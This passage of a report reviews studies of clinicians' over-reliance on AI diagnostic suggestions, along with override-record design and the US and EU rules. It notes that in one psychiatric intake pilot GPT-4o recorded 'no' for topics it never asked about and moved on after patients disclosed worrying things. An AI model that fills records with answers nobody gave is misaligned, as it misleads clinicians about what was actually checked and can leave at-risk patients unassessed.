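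The late list nearly showed GPs which questions they had missed, but it made little difference. Perhaps GPs find it hard to reopen a case after settling on a diagnosis. The researchers detected no effect on how much information the GPs asked for, so the early list may have led them to ask different questions or to interpret the same answers differently. The lists were fixed rather than generated by a learned policy, and they always contained the right diagnosis. A list without it, like some of those in Saley and colleagues' network, might mislead GPs as much as the early list helped them.

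Kourtidis and colleagues tested how early diagnostic suggestions affect British family doctors in three online experiments and found no clear, consistent effect. In the first experiment, 194 doctors ordered an average of 3.2 investigations per case whether or not they saw a list of suggested diagnoses. Confidence mattered more, as doctors who were surer of their first diagnosis then looked for less information, interpreted it with more bias and changed their minds less often. The researchers suspect that some doctors become surer of their own guess when they see it on a list. A recommended question that fits what a doctor already suspects might have the same effect, but the researchers did not test that.

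### A live assistant that suggests questions

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes the experiment closest to this report's subject. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In 140 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to do. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

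When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time in consultations where they could see the assistant and 38.8% of the time in those where it ran unseen. Over-reliance therefore can't explain all the matches among doctors who saw it. The difference of 17 percentage points is uncertain (95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8), so the true effect could be zero or very large.

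The assistant and the doctors agreed at a high rate even when the doctors saw no display, because the assistant heard only the conversation that the doctor led. If the doctor never asked the crucial question, the assistant lacked the answer too, and both could make the same mistake. A clinician who treats the assistant's agreement as independent confirmation is therefore relying on it too much, even if it doesn't change any decisions.

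The assistant raised accuracy by about 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by about 8 on the easiest. The researchers defined difficulty by how well doctors had done without the assistant, so chance would exaggerate both figures. Still, a doctor who already has the right answer has little to gain from more suggestions. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the assistant, so there is no sign that doctors cut their questioning short. The researchers did not measure which suggested questions doctors asked or which of their own questions they dropped.

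### AI opinion first or second

If early suggestions anchor clinicians, they could form their own opinion before seeing them. UCLA Health's *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence* describes a framework that supports this precaution because immediate information can bias a doctor's interpretation, while delayed cues may help preserve diagnostic skill.

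In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to see a GPT-4 system's opinion either before or after giving their own. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. In both groups, the system could also summarize where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

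Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who started with conventional resources scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores was too small for the trial to detect reliably. The trial scored next steps but reported them only in combination with the final diagnosis, and on that combined score the AI-first group did 8.9 points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

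This result doesn't show that having the AI go second causes harm, or that the AI-first group avoided over-reliance. The AI scored 87% on its own, so physicians could have raised their scores by copying it. When the AI went second, the combined score rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

Letting the physician go first also created a problem, because the AI's next steps then matched the physician's more often. The researchers told the system to analyse each case independently, but physicians pasted in their own answers along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the next steps of physician and AI overlapped completely in 52% of cases when the physician had gone first, and in 24% when the AI had. Lopez and colleagues found the same tendency in other models. A second opinion that repeats the physician's plan is unlikely to include a test the plan leaves out.

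Every case came with its history, examination and laboratory results already written out, so the trial could not show whether either order affects what clinicians ask.

### Deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can measure over-reliance directly by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues did this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

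The physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the flawed advice affected only the three cases it concerned, it lowered scores on each of those by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in both groups chose to consult the model, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice. The score covers both the physicians' diagnoses and the quality of the diagnostic steps they recommended. The flawed advice may therefore have worsened their choice of tests, but it is impossible to confirm this from the combined score.

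*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment on mammograms that found an even larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

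Explanations may not do much to prevent over-reliance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

These experiments include far more errors than a good system would make, so they estimate the effect of wrong advice, not how often patients would be harmed. In a trial of AI for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists lost a correct answer by adopting a wrong AI prediction in only 12 of 5,264 observations. The AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so about one in ten of its errors had this effect. AI advice can also introduce more errors than it corrects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples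 reversed a correct judgement because of wrong AI output in 38 of 560 assessments, and corrected a wrong one in only 29. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

All of the advice in these experiments appeared on screen as an answer that clinicians could check. None of them had to notice a missing question, which would presumably be harder. A comparable trial of question-choosing software would deliberately leave out a crucial question and count how many clinicians asked it anyway.

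### Who accepts the advice?

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) examined how clinicians' acceptance of an AI's diagnoses varies with experience. Thirteen ear specialists and trainees in South Korea diagnosed 100 images of eardrums, then diagnosed them again three months later with the AI's diagnosis on the screen. The AI was right on 95 of the 100. It gave only a diagnosis for each image, with no suggested questions, confidence scores or reasons.

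| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis when it differed from their own | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Right after rejecting it | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| Correct first diagnoses lost | 15 of 300 | 11 of 500 | 20 of 500 |

The professors accepted the AI's diagnosis least often and ended up less accurate than the senior residents. Their experience made them more accurate without the AI but not especially good at deciding when to reject it. The junior residents rejected the AI's diagnosis 48 times and were right in only 8 of those cases. There were only three professors and five residents at each level, so one or two unusual people could account for some of these differences.

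Altogether, clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses in the second session and changed 46 correct ones to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first diagnosis, so only the other 13 could be due to over-reliance. Yi and colleagues think the clinicians in the 33 cases read the same image differently three months later. This inconsistency, together with any learning between the sessions, probably accounts for some of the 384 corrections too.

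### When the software interviews the patient first

Clinicians depend most on a system's choice of questions when the system asks them all before the visit. Brodeur and colleagues studied this arrangement at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with urgent but non-emergency complaints chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before their appointment. AMIE took a history and told them which diagnoses they might discuss with their clinician. The clinician then received the transcript and a summary that included those diagnoses.

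A physician watched each chat live over a video call, with instructions to stop it if there was a risk of harm or if the patient became seriously distressed or asked to end it. No chat had to be stopped, but the physicians made remarks to three patients. In one case, the physician clarified the patient's symptoms to check for a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. The physician may have been filling a gap in AMIE's questions.

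Clinicians completed surveys for 60 visits. They had looked at the chat transcript before 44 of these visits and had no chance to read it before the other 16. For the remaining 38 visits, it is not known whether they looked at it. In 57% of the 44 surveys, clinicians reported that the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews, clinicians said that visits had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and that they had more time for counselling. Verifying a history is more likely to reveal a wrong answer than a question that nobody asked. Supervisors warned of anchoring and over-reliance.

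AMIE's histories seem to have had few large gaps. Reviewers judged the past medical history inadequate in two of 98 cases, the family history in four and the medication history in one. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. This figure may overstate AMIE's accuracy, because no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases. If a clinician read AMIE's list and settled on one of its suggestions, that suggestion would count as correct.

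AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount over the conversation whether or not its final list of diagnoses was right, so its growing confidence didn't indicate that it had asked enough questions. Because the study had no comparison group, it can't show whether clinicians who received a summary asked fewer questions of their own or missed more diagnoses.

A small pilot study shows how a history can look more complete than it is. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, compared six interviews by psychiatrists and psychologists with ten by GPT-4o. All the interviews were text chats with simulated patients. A form had fields for ten facts about each patient, such as previous treatment and alcohol use. GPT-4o's interviews left 22% of these fields unclear, while the clinicians' interviews left 50% unclear. GPT-4o also uncovered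 22 of the 25 facts that were present in its patients, while the clinicians uncovered 7 of the 18 present in theirs.

But in the model's interviews, an average of about two completed fields per patient concerned topics that had never come up, compared with fewer than one in the clinicians' interviews. All of these fields said "no", and nearly all were correct, because "no" was the usual answer. A clinician who reads "no" on the form will probably assume that someone asked. The guess will be wrong for the unusual patient whose answer is "yes", and the question is meant to find those patients.

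The model also detected a safety concern in nine of ten interviews, while the clinicians detected one in three of six, but the model obtained further detail in only three of its nine. In six interviews the simulated patient disclosed something worrying and the model changed the subject without acknowledging it. One clinician spent six consecutive turns on a similar evasive reply. Such follow-up leaves less time for the rest of the form, which may partly explain why the clinicians left fields empty. They also had only 20 minutes, whereas intake interviews at their hospital often last more than an hour. The percentages are rough because there were so few interviews, but they show why counting completed fields is a poor way to measure how well software questions a patient.

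### Do clinicians lose skill or learn?

Over-reliance could grow if clinicians who no longer choose their own questions become worse at choosing them. They would then be less likely to notice a missing question and would have more reason to depend on the software. The results for the junior residents show why this matters, since trainees who were weak at diagnosis on their own were also poor at judging when to reject the AI. The framework that UCLA Health describes lists loss of diagnostic skill as a risk of long-term reliance, and Yi and colleagues raise a similar concern about trainees, but neither measured it. To do so, researchers would have to test clinicians without the software before and after months of use.

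There is also little evidence that clinicians learn from using these systems. In Kourtidis and colleagues' first experiment, each doctor saw one case with a list of suggestions and one without. Doctors who saw the list with their first case became less certain of their initial diagnoses and changed them more often across the two cases. The researchers suggest that the list may have encouraged doctors to stay open-minded after it was removed, but the experiment lasted only about ten minutes, so it can't show whether the habit would last. At Penda Health, clinicians learned to avoid some red alerts, but perhaps mainly by writing fuller notes.

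The residents in the ear-disease study made their large gains with the AI on the screen, so those gains are not evidence of learning. Clinicians may learn more if they predict the next question before looking at the recommendation than if they just read each question aloud, because predicting gives them practice and feedback. That is a guess, and none of these studies compared the two approaches.

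### The case for following a system that nobody can check

If a system is right more often than the clinician, following it may be best for patients even when nobody can check its reasons. Doctors already rely on laboratory analysers without being able to explain how they work, because the analysers have a good record.

The ear-disease study supports this argument for diagnoses. The AI was wrong on five images, so across 13 clinicians it was wrong in at most 65 assessments. Clinicians initially disagreed with it 499 times, and it was right in at least 87% of those cases. They rejected its advice 104 times, and the advice was correct in at least 55 of those cases. All three groups would have scored higher if they had always followed it.

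Trials of language models show the same pattern, but less consistently. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided physicians, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In a newer trial by Everett and colleagues, the gap between the AI alone and physicians using it was small and not statistically significant.

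Clinicians can also rely too much on an AI when they can check its reasons. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians an AI that answered questions about skin disease and cited its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The citations were informative, since the AI was right on 93% of questions when physicians judged that a source supported its answer and on 66% when they judged that none did. But when a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 23 times out of 25 if no source seemed to support the AI, and only 8 times out of 23 if one did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder.

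A good diagnostic record is weaker support for following a system's choice of questions, because a system can diagnose correctly without asking everything it should. AMIE could list the right disease even when a supervisor had filled a gap in the patient history it took. The best evidence for letting a system choose the questions is that MAI-DxO outperformed physicians, but that comparison used only simulated cases. A track record for choosing questions is also hard to build, because nobody learns what the unasked questions would have revealed.

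Following a system's questions also demands less of a clinician than following its diagnoses. A clinician can rank only one of two conflicting diagnoses first, but can ask both the recommended question and one of their own in a few extra seconds. Clinicians therefore have good reason to ask the questions an accurate system recommends, but much less reason to stop asking when the system stops. The choice is harder for tests, because each extra test can cost money, delay treatment or harm the patient.

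## How should overrides be designed for, recorded and learned from?

A clinician who skips a recommended test may spare the patient an unnecessary procedure or miss a serious disease. A log that contains only the word "declined" looks the same either way. To tell good overrides from bad ones, a hospital needs to know what the software recommended and why, what the clinician did instead, and what happened to the patient.

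### What an override record should contain

The table shows a possible record for the patient with the cough. After the chest X-ray, the program recommends a sputum test for tuberculosis, but the doctor treats the patient for pneumonia without ordering it. The expected losses include the cost of each test and use the same invented figures as before, plus the assumption that a CT scan misses one in twenty cases of tuberculosis.

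| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Findings so far | Cough, fever, shadow on the chest X-ray |
| Differential | Pneumonia 79%, tuberculosis 20%, bronchitis 1% |
| Recommendation | Sputum test (expected loss 30) |
| Alternatives | CT scan (60); stop and treat for pneumonia (200) |
| Display | Software version 3.1; doctor opened the recommendation at 10:42 |
| What the doctor did | Started pneumonia treatment at 10:45, ordered no test |
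| Reason | Patient refused, test unavailable, or doctor disagreed |
| Later outcome | Not yet known; clinic to phone the patient in eight weeks |

When it makes a recommendation, the software has to save its differential diagnosis and the alternative questions or tests, because a later version may calculate different ones. It should also record whether and when the clinician saw the recommendation, because a clinician who never saw it did not overrule it. The hospital needs the same record when clinicians follow a recommendation, because records of overrides alone would miss bad advice that clinicians accepted.

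When a clinician overrides a recommendation, the software can record nearly everything except the reason. *Learning from Disagreement*, a 2026 proposal from the company Altitude, warns that even ten seconds of form-filling is too much when clinicians handle dozens of recommendations an hour, and suggests one or two clicks instead. It also advises linking each rejected recommendation to what the clinician did next for the same patient. This is fairly easy for tests, because the order appears in the record. For spoken questions, the software would have to recognise when a doctor had reworded the recommended question or only postponed it.

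### Three reasons for the same override

If the patient refuses to give a sample, tuberculosis is still as likely as before, so the program should keep its estimate of 20% and offer the CT scan, which still has a much lower expected loss than stopping. The doctor could also ask why the patient refused, since someone who can't produce a sample now may be willing to bring one tomorrow. One refusal isn't evidence that the test was bad advice, but if many patients refuse, the program probably underestimates how unpleasant they find it.

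If the laboratory had run out of test kits, the program should again offer the scan, and someone has to tell whoever orders the supplies. Penda stopped AI Consult from suggesting tests that its clinics don't have, but the alerts therefore no longer show how often patients need those tests. The software could count these cases without displaying an alert.

If the doctor thinks tuberculosis is unlikely, it helps to ask for a probability. If that probability is p, stopping has an expected loss of 1,000 × p and the sputum test has an expected loss of 10 + 100 × p, so the test is worth doing whenever p is above 1.1%. A doctor who skips the test despite estimating 5% must disagree with the losses the program uses. If the estimate is 0.5%, the doctor may know something missing from the program's findings, such as that an X-ray from three years ago showed the same shadow. The program should then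 add the old X-ray to the findings and recalculate. If the doctor still disagrees with the recommendation when both are based on the same facts, other physicians could review the case without knowing which step the program proposed.

Clinicians who overruled SmartAlert most often cited medical necessity, a reason too vague to separate these situations. A short list of specific reasons, with an optional text box for anything unusual, would be more useful.

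One patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether an override was right, so a hospital would have to compare many similar overrides and contact patients who didn't come back.

### Why a low override rate is a poor target

*Learning from Disagreement* cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. These alerts concern prescriptions, so they are only indirect evidence about questions and tests. We also can't tell from these override rates which software was better, because they don't measure how many of the rejected alerts were right. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians rejected only 23% of alerts outright, but most of the rejected alerts were good.

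A developer can easily lower the override rate without improving the advice. Suppose clinicians override 4 of the software's 80 routine recommendations a day and 10 of its 20 difficult ones. The override rate is 14%. If the developer removes the difficult recommendations, the rate falls to 5%, but clinicians lose the 10 difficult recommendations they used to follow each day. Requiring a written justification for every override would also lower the rate, partly because busy clinicians would accept recommendations they disagreed with to avoid the writing.

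Clinicians may also follow advice without thinking about it. *Learning from Disagreement* describes a hypothetical clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations with little scrutiny. This looks like agreement but gives almost no information about whether the advice is good. Having physicians rate a random sample of followed and overridden recommendations would be a better way to measure the quality of the advice.

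### The study in which overrides fell from 87.64% to 33.29%

Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, report that their method reduced the override rate for AI-generated diagnoses from 87.64% to 33.29%. But no clinician overrode anything in this study. The data were 6,689 cardiovascular cases from the records of patients admitted to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. A language model, Qwen 2.5, generated a diagnosis for each case, and a formula decided whether to count it as overridden:

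score = w₁ × confidence + w₂ × similarity + w₃ × length

Confidence is the model's own rating of its diagnosis. Similarity measures how close the diagnosis is in meaning to the one in the hospital record. Length is 1 for a diagnosis of 30 to 100 characters and 0.7 for any other. The model also rated how clear its explanation was, and this rating determined the three weights and the threshold. A score below the threshold counted as an override.

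A diagnosis of suitable length, with a confidence score of 0.8 and a similarity of only 0.2 to the recorded diagnosis, can count as accepted or overridden depending on how the model rates the transparency of its explanation. If the rating is high, the score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.66, which is above the threshold of 0.55, so the diagnosis counts as accepted. If the rating is moderate, the weights change and the score is 0.64, which is below the new threshold of 0.65, so the diagnosis counts as overridden.

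Yu and colleagues reached the lower override rate by repeatedly adjusting the thresholds and other settings. They could have reached 0% by setting the thresholds low enough. They tried to balance the risk of accepting wrong diagnoses against that of rejecting right ones. However, they don't report how many diagnoses were right before or after the adjustments, so the study provides no evidence that more diagnoses were right afterwards.

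It also can't show that clinicians trust confident models more. The formula overrode 99.3% of diagnoses in the lowest confidence range and 1.7% in the highest, but confidence is one of its terms, so a pattern like this was bound to appear. The formula would also be hard to use on a new patient, because it requires the recorded diagnosis. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to compare its decisions with those of real physicians. Until they do, the 33% shouldn't be compared with the 46 to 96% for medication alerts, where real clinicians made the decisions.

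### Treating overrides as training data

*Learning from Disagreement* proposes training the system on clinicians' overrides. Developers already train chatbots on people's choices between two answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. An override similarly shows which of two actions a clinician preferred for a particular patient. The proposal concerns treatment of chronic diseases, not the order of diagnostic questions.

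The model assigns a value R to each action, given the patient's condition and how the clinic is paid. It then estimates the chance that a clinician prefers an alternative a to the recommendation r:

P(a preferred to r) = σ(β × [R(a) − R(r)]), with β = β₀ + β₁ × κ

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The clinician's capability in that area of medicine, κ, ranges from 0 to 1. More capable clinicians choose the better action more reliably, so the system learns more from their choices.

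The paper explains the need for κ with an example about a drug for heart failure. Suppose a system recommends that 50 clinicians prescribe the drug. The 15 who have experience with it do so, but the other 35 have little experience with it and refer their patients to a cardiologist instead. If the system gave every clinician equal weight, it would treat referral as the better choice and stop recommending the drug. The paper calls this suppression bias.

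For example, if β₀ is 0.5 and β₁ is 2.5, an experienced clinician with a κ of 1 has a weight of 3, and an inexperienced one with a κ of 0.2 has a weight of 1. The 15 experienced clinicians provide 45 units of evidence for the drug and the other 35 provide 35 units against it, so the system keeps the recommendation. The result is sensitive to the estimates of capability. If the system estimated the experienced clinicians' κ at 0.7, their total would fall to about 34, and it would drop the drug.

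The system first estimates κ roughly, from a clinician's credentials and experience. Later it estimates κ from how well its current values predict the clinician's choices. A clinician who often disagrees with the system therefore gets a low κ, even if the clinician is right and the system is wrong. *Learning from Disagreement* acknowledges this circularity. As a safeguard, it proposes checking the trained model against patients' outcomes and rejecting it if the actions it favors go with worse results. That check assumes that the clinic learns the outcomes and can tell what caused them. This is particularly difficult when the skipped step is a diagnostic test.

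The proposal also sorts overrides into five types, each with a different use in training:

- Context: the clinician knows something about the patient that the system doesn't, so the system needs more information.
- Judgement: the clinician has the same information and disagrees, so the system revises its values.
- Workflow: the clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools, so the system ignores the override.
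- Protocol: a local rule requires something else, so the system learns the rule.
- Capability: the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to follow the advice, so the system offers more support.

The missing test kit would be a workflow override. Patient refusal has no type of its own, a serious gap for software that recommends questions and tests. The system has to infer the type, often from patterns in the clinician's behaviour, and could easily misclassify a judgement override as lack of skill.

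The paper reports no test results. It came from Altitude's work on a single live platform, and the company says validation is under way.

### Learning clinicians' mistakes, and the system's own

Training on overrides can teach a system to repeat clinicians' errors. A system that treated every rejection in the Kenyan trial as a correction would mostly have learned to withhold good advice. Giving more weight to capable clinicians would help only if they were the ones who rejected the bad alerts. *Learning from Disagreement* warns that experienced clinicians may share a bad habit, which the weights would reinforce. Clinicians may also treat patients from some groups differently without a medical reason, and the proposal does not yet include a way to stop the system from learning this.

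Even when clinicians never override the software, its advice can distort the records used to train later models. Among 1,000 patients like the one with the headache, 20 have a brain haemorrhage. Suppose the software recommends asking about the speed of onset for a random half of them, and clinicians ask only when it does. If they scan every patient who says yes, they find 8 or 9 haemorrhages. The records of the other 11 or 12 patients with haemorrhages will give migraine or tension headache as the diagnosis unless those patients come back. A model trained on these records would estimate the risk of haemorrhage at about 0.9% instead of 2%. This would lower the question's estimated value, so the model would probably recommend it less often, and the next set of records would contain even fewer haemorrhages.

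*Learning from Disagreement* calls a similar effect the no-self-correction problem. Once a system stops making a recommendation, clinicians can neither follow nor overrule it, so the system gets no evidence that it was wrong to stop. The paper suggests occasionally showing recommendations the system now ranks low, comparing its advice with guidelines, and monitoring what it has stopped recommending.

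Random sampling is easy to do for questions. In headache visits where the software would otherwise skip the question, it could ask a random one in twenty patients how quickly the headache came on. Each of those patients would then count as 20 in the next training set, and the records would also be more useful for judging new policies. Random CT scans would be much harder to justify because of the radiation, so a hospital could instead keep a separate set of cases in which physicians established the diagnosis without the software's help.

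### What the US and EU rules require

In the United States, a law from 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued on January 29, explains the four conditions that exempt software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
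2. It works with medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

One of the FDA's examples is software that ranks diagnostic tests based on a patient's symptoms. It is exempt from the FDA's device rules if a clinician can review the basis for the ranking. ACTMED's scores for each test seem to fit this description better than LA-CDM's single next step. The FDA does not intend to enforce those rules against software that gives only one option, provided that option is the only clinically appropriate one and the software meets the other conditions.

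Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the reasons. Software that makes recommendations to patients instead of clinicians is also a device. For exempt software, the FDA recommends describing the method, data and validation studies in plain language and showing which patient information is missing. It is not obvious how a system that relies on prompting a language model would follow this advice, since its written reasons may not reflect how it chose the question.

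The FDA counts it as over-reliance when a user fails to act because the software gave no prompt. Independent review offers limited protection against this error, because the software gives no reasons to examine for a question it never raised.

The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for high-risk systems. According to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*, these include software that is itself a medical device and must be assessed by an outside body. Article 14, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard, override or reverse its output.

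This duty does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed it to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. For a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes triage of emergency patients, it applies from December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

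The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 under which most of the AI Act would no longer apply directly to these devices. *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, on caleaeuropeana.ro, reports that on December 3, 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee supported removing requirements that duplicate device law, while keeping rules on human supervision of high-risk devices. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the committee's position is law yet.

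Article 14 gives clinicians the power to disregard a recommendation, but doesn't ensure that they use it well. It does not require anyone to record the reason for an override or find out whether the decision was right.

### A trial that would measure overrides

Microsoft's researchers plan to work with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center to test how well MAI-DxO triages patients (sorts them by urgency) in emergency department waiting rooms. Unlike SDBench, a waiting room includes many patients who turn out to have nothing serious. But triage ends with a level of urgency, so a good result would not show that clinicians overrule the system's questions wisely unless the researchers also recorded each recommendation and how clinicians responded to it.

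A trial designed to measure overrides could enrol adults who come to an emergency department with a headache, chest pain or abdominal pain and don't need immediate treatment. The software would show one recommended question or test and two alternatives, and its developers would not change it during the trial. The trial could work like this:

1. Researchers randomly assign clinicians to see the recommendations or to work without them while the software logs what it would have recommended.
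2. In a random half of visits with recommendations, clinicians enter their own next step before seeing the software's, which shows how often the advice changes their minds.
3. In a random sample of visits in both groups, a research nurse sees the patient before they leave. The nurse asks any recommended questions that the clinician skipped, plus a fixed set about dangerous diseases, and reports alarming answers to the clinician at once.
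4. If the patient consents, the laboratory uses leftover blood to run recommended blood tests that the clinician did not order.
5. A panel of physicians rates the software's step and the clinician's step at the same point in the visit. The panel sees only what the clinician knew at that point, with no label showing who proposed which step and no information about the outcome.
6. Researchers contact every patient after 30 days and check other hospitals' records for missed diagnoses.

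The nurse's interviews would provide answers to questions that clinicians chose not to ask, which ordinary records lack. They would also help to measure over-reliance. If clinicians who saw the recommendations skipped more of the important questions about dangerous diseases than clinicians who didn't see them, the software had probably made them less thorough. Clinicians should not know in advance which visits the nurse will check, or they might leave questions for the nurse to ask.

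The panel's ratings would provide the figures needed to calculate whether overrides help: how often clinicians override right recommendations, how often they override wrong ones, and how often their own choice is adequate. Suppose 20% of recommendations are wrong and clinicians override about 60% of those. To estimate that 60% to within 5 percentage points, the panel would need to rate about 370 wrong recommendations, or 1,850 recommendations in total. Decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar, so doubling the total to 3,700 would be safer. That is about 740 visits with five recommendations each. A more accurate system would need a larger trial because it would make fewer wrong recommendations.

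Measuring the effect on patients would take many more visits. The trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed serious diagnoses from 2% to 1%. It would need more after allowing for the same clinician making similar decisions for different patients.

Researchers would have to use simulated patients to test whether an emergency department's clinicians notice when the software leaves out a crucial question about a rare disease, because it would be unethical to plant dangerous advice in a working department.
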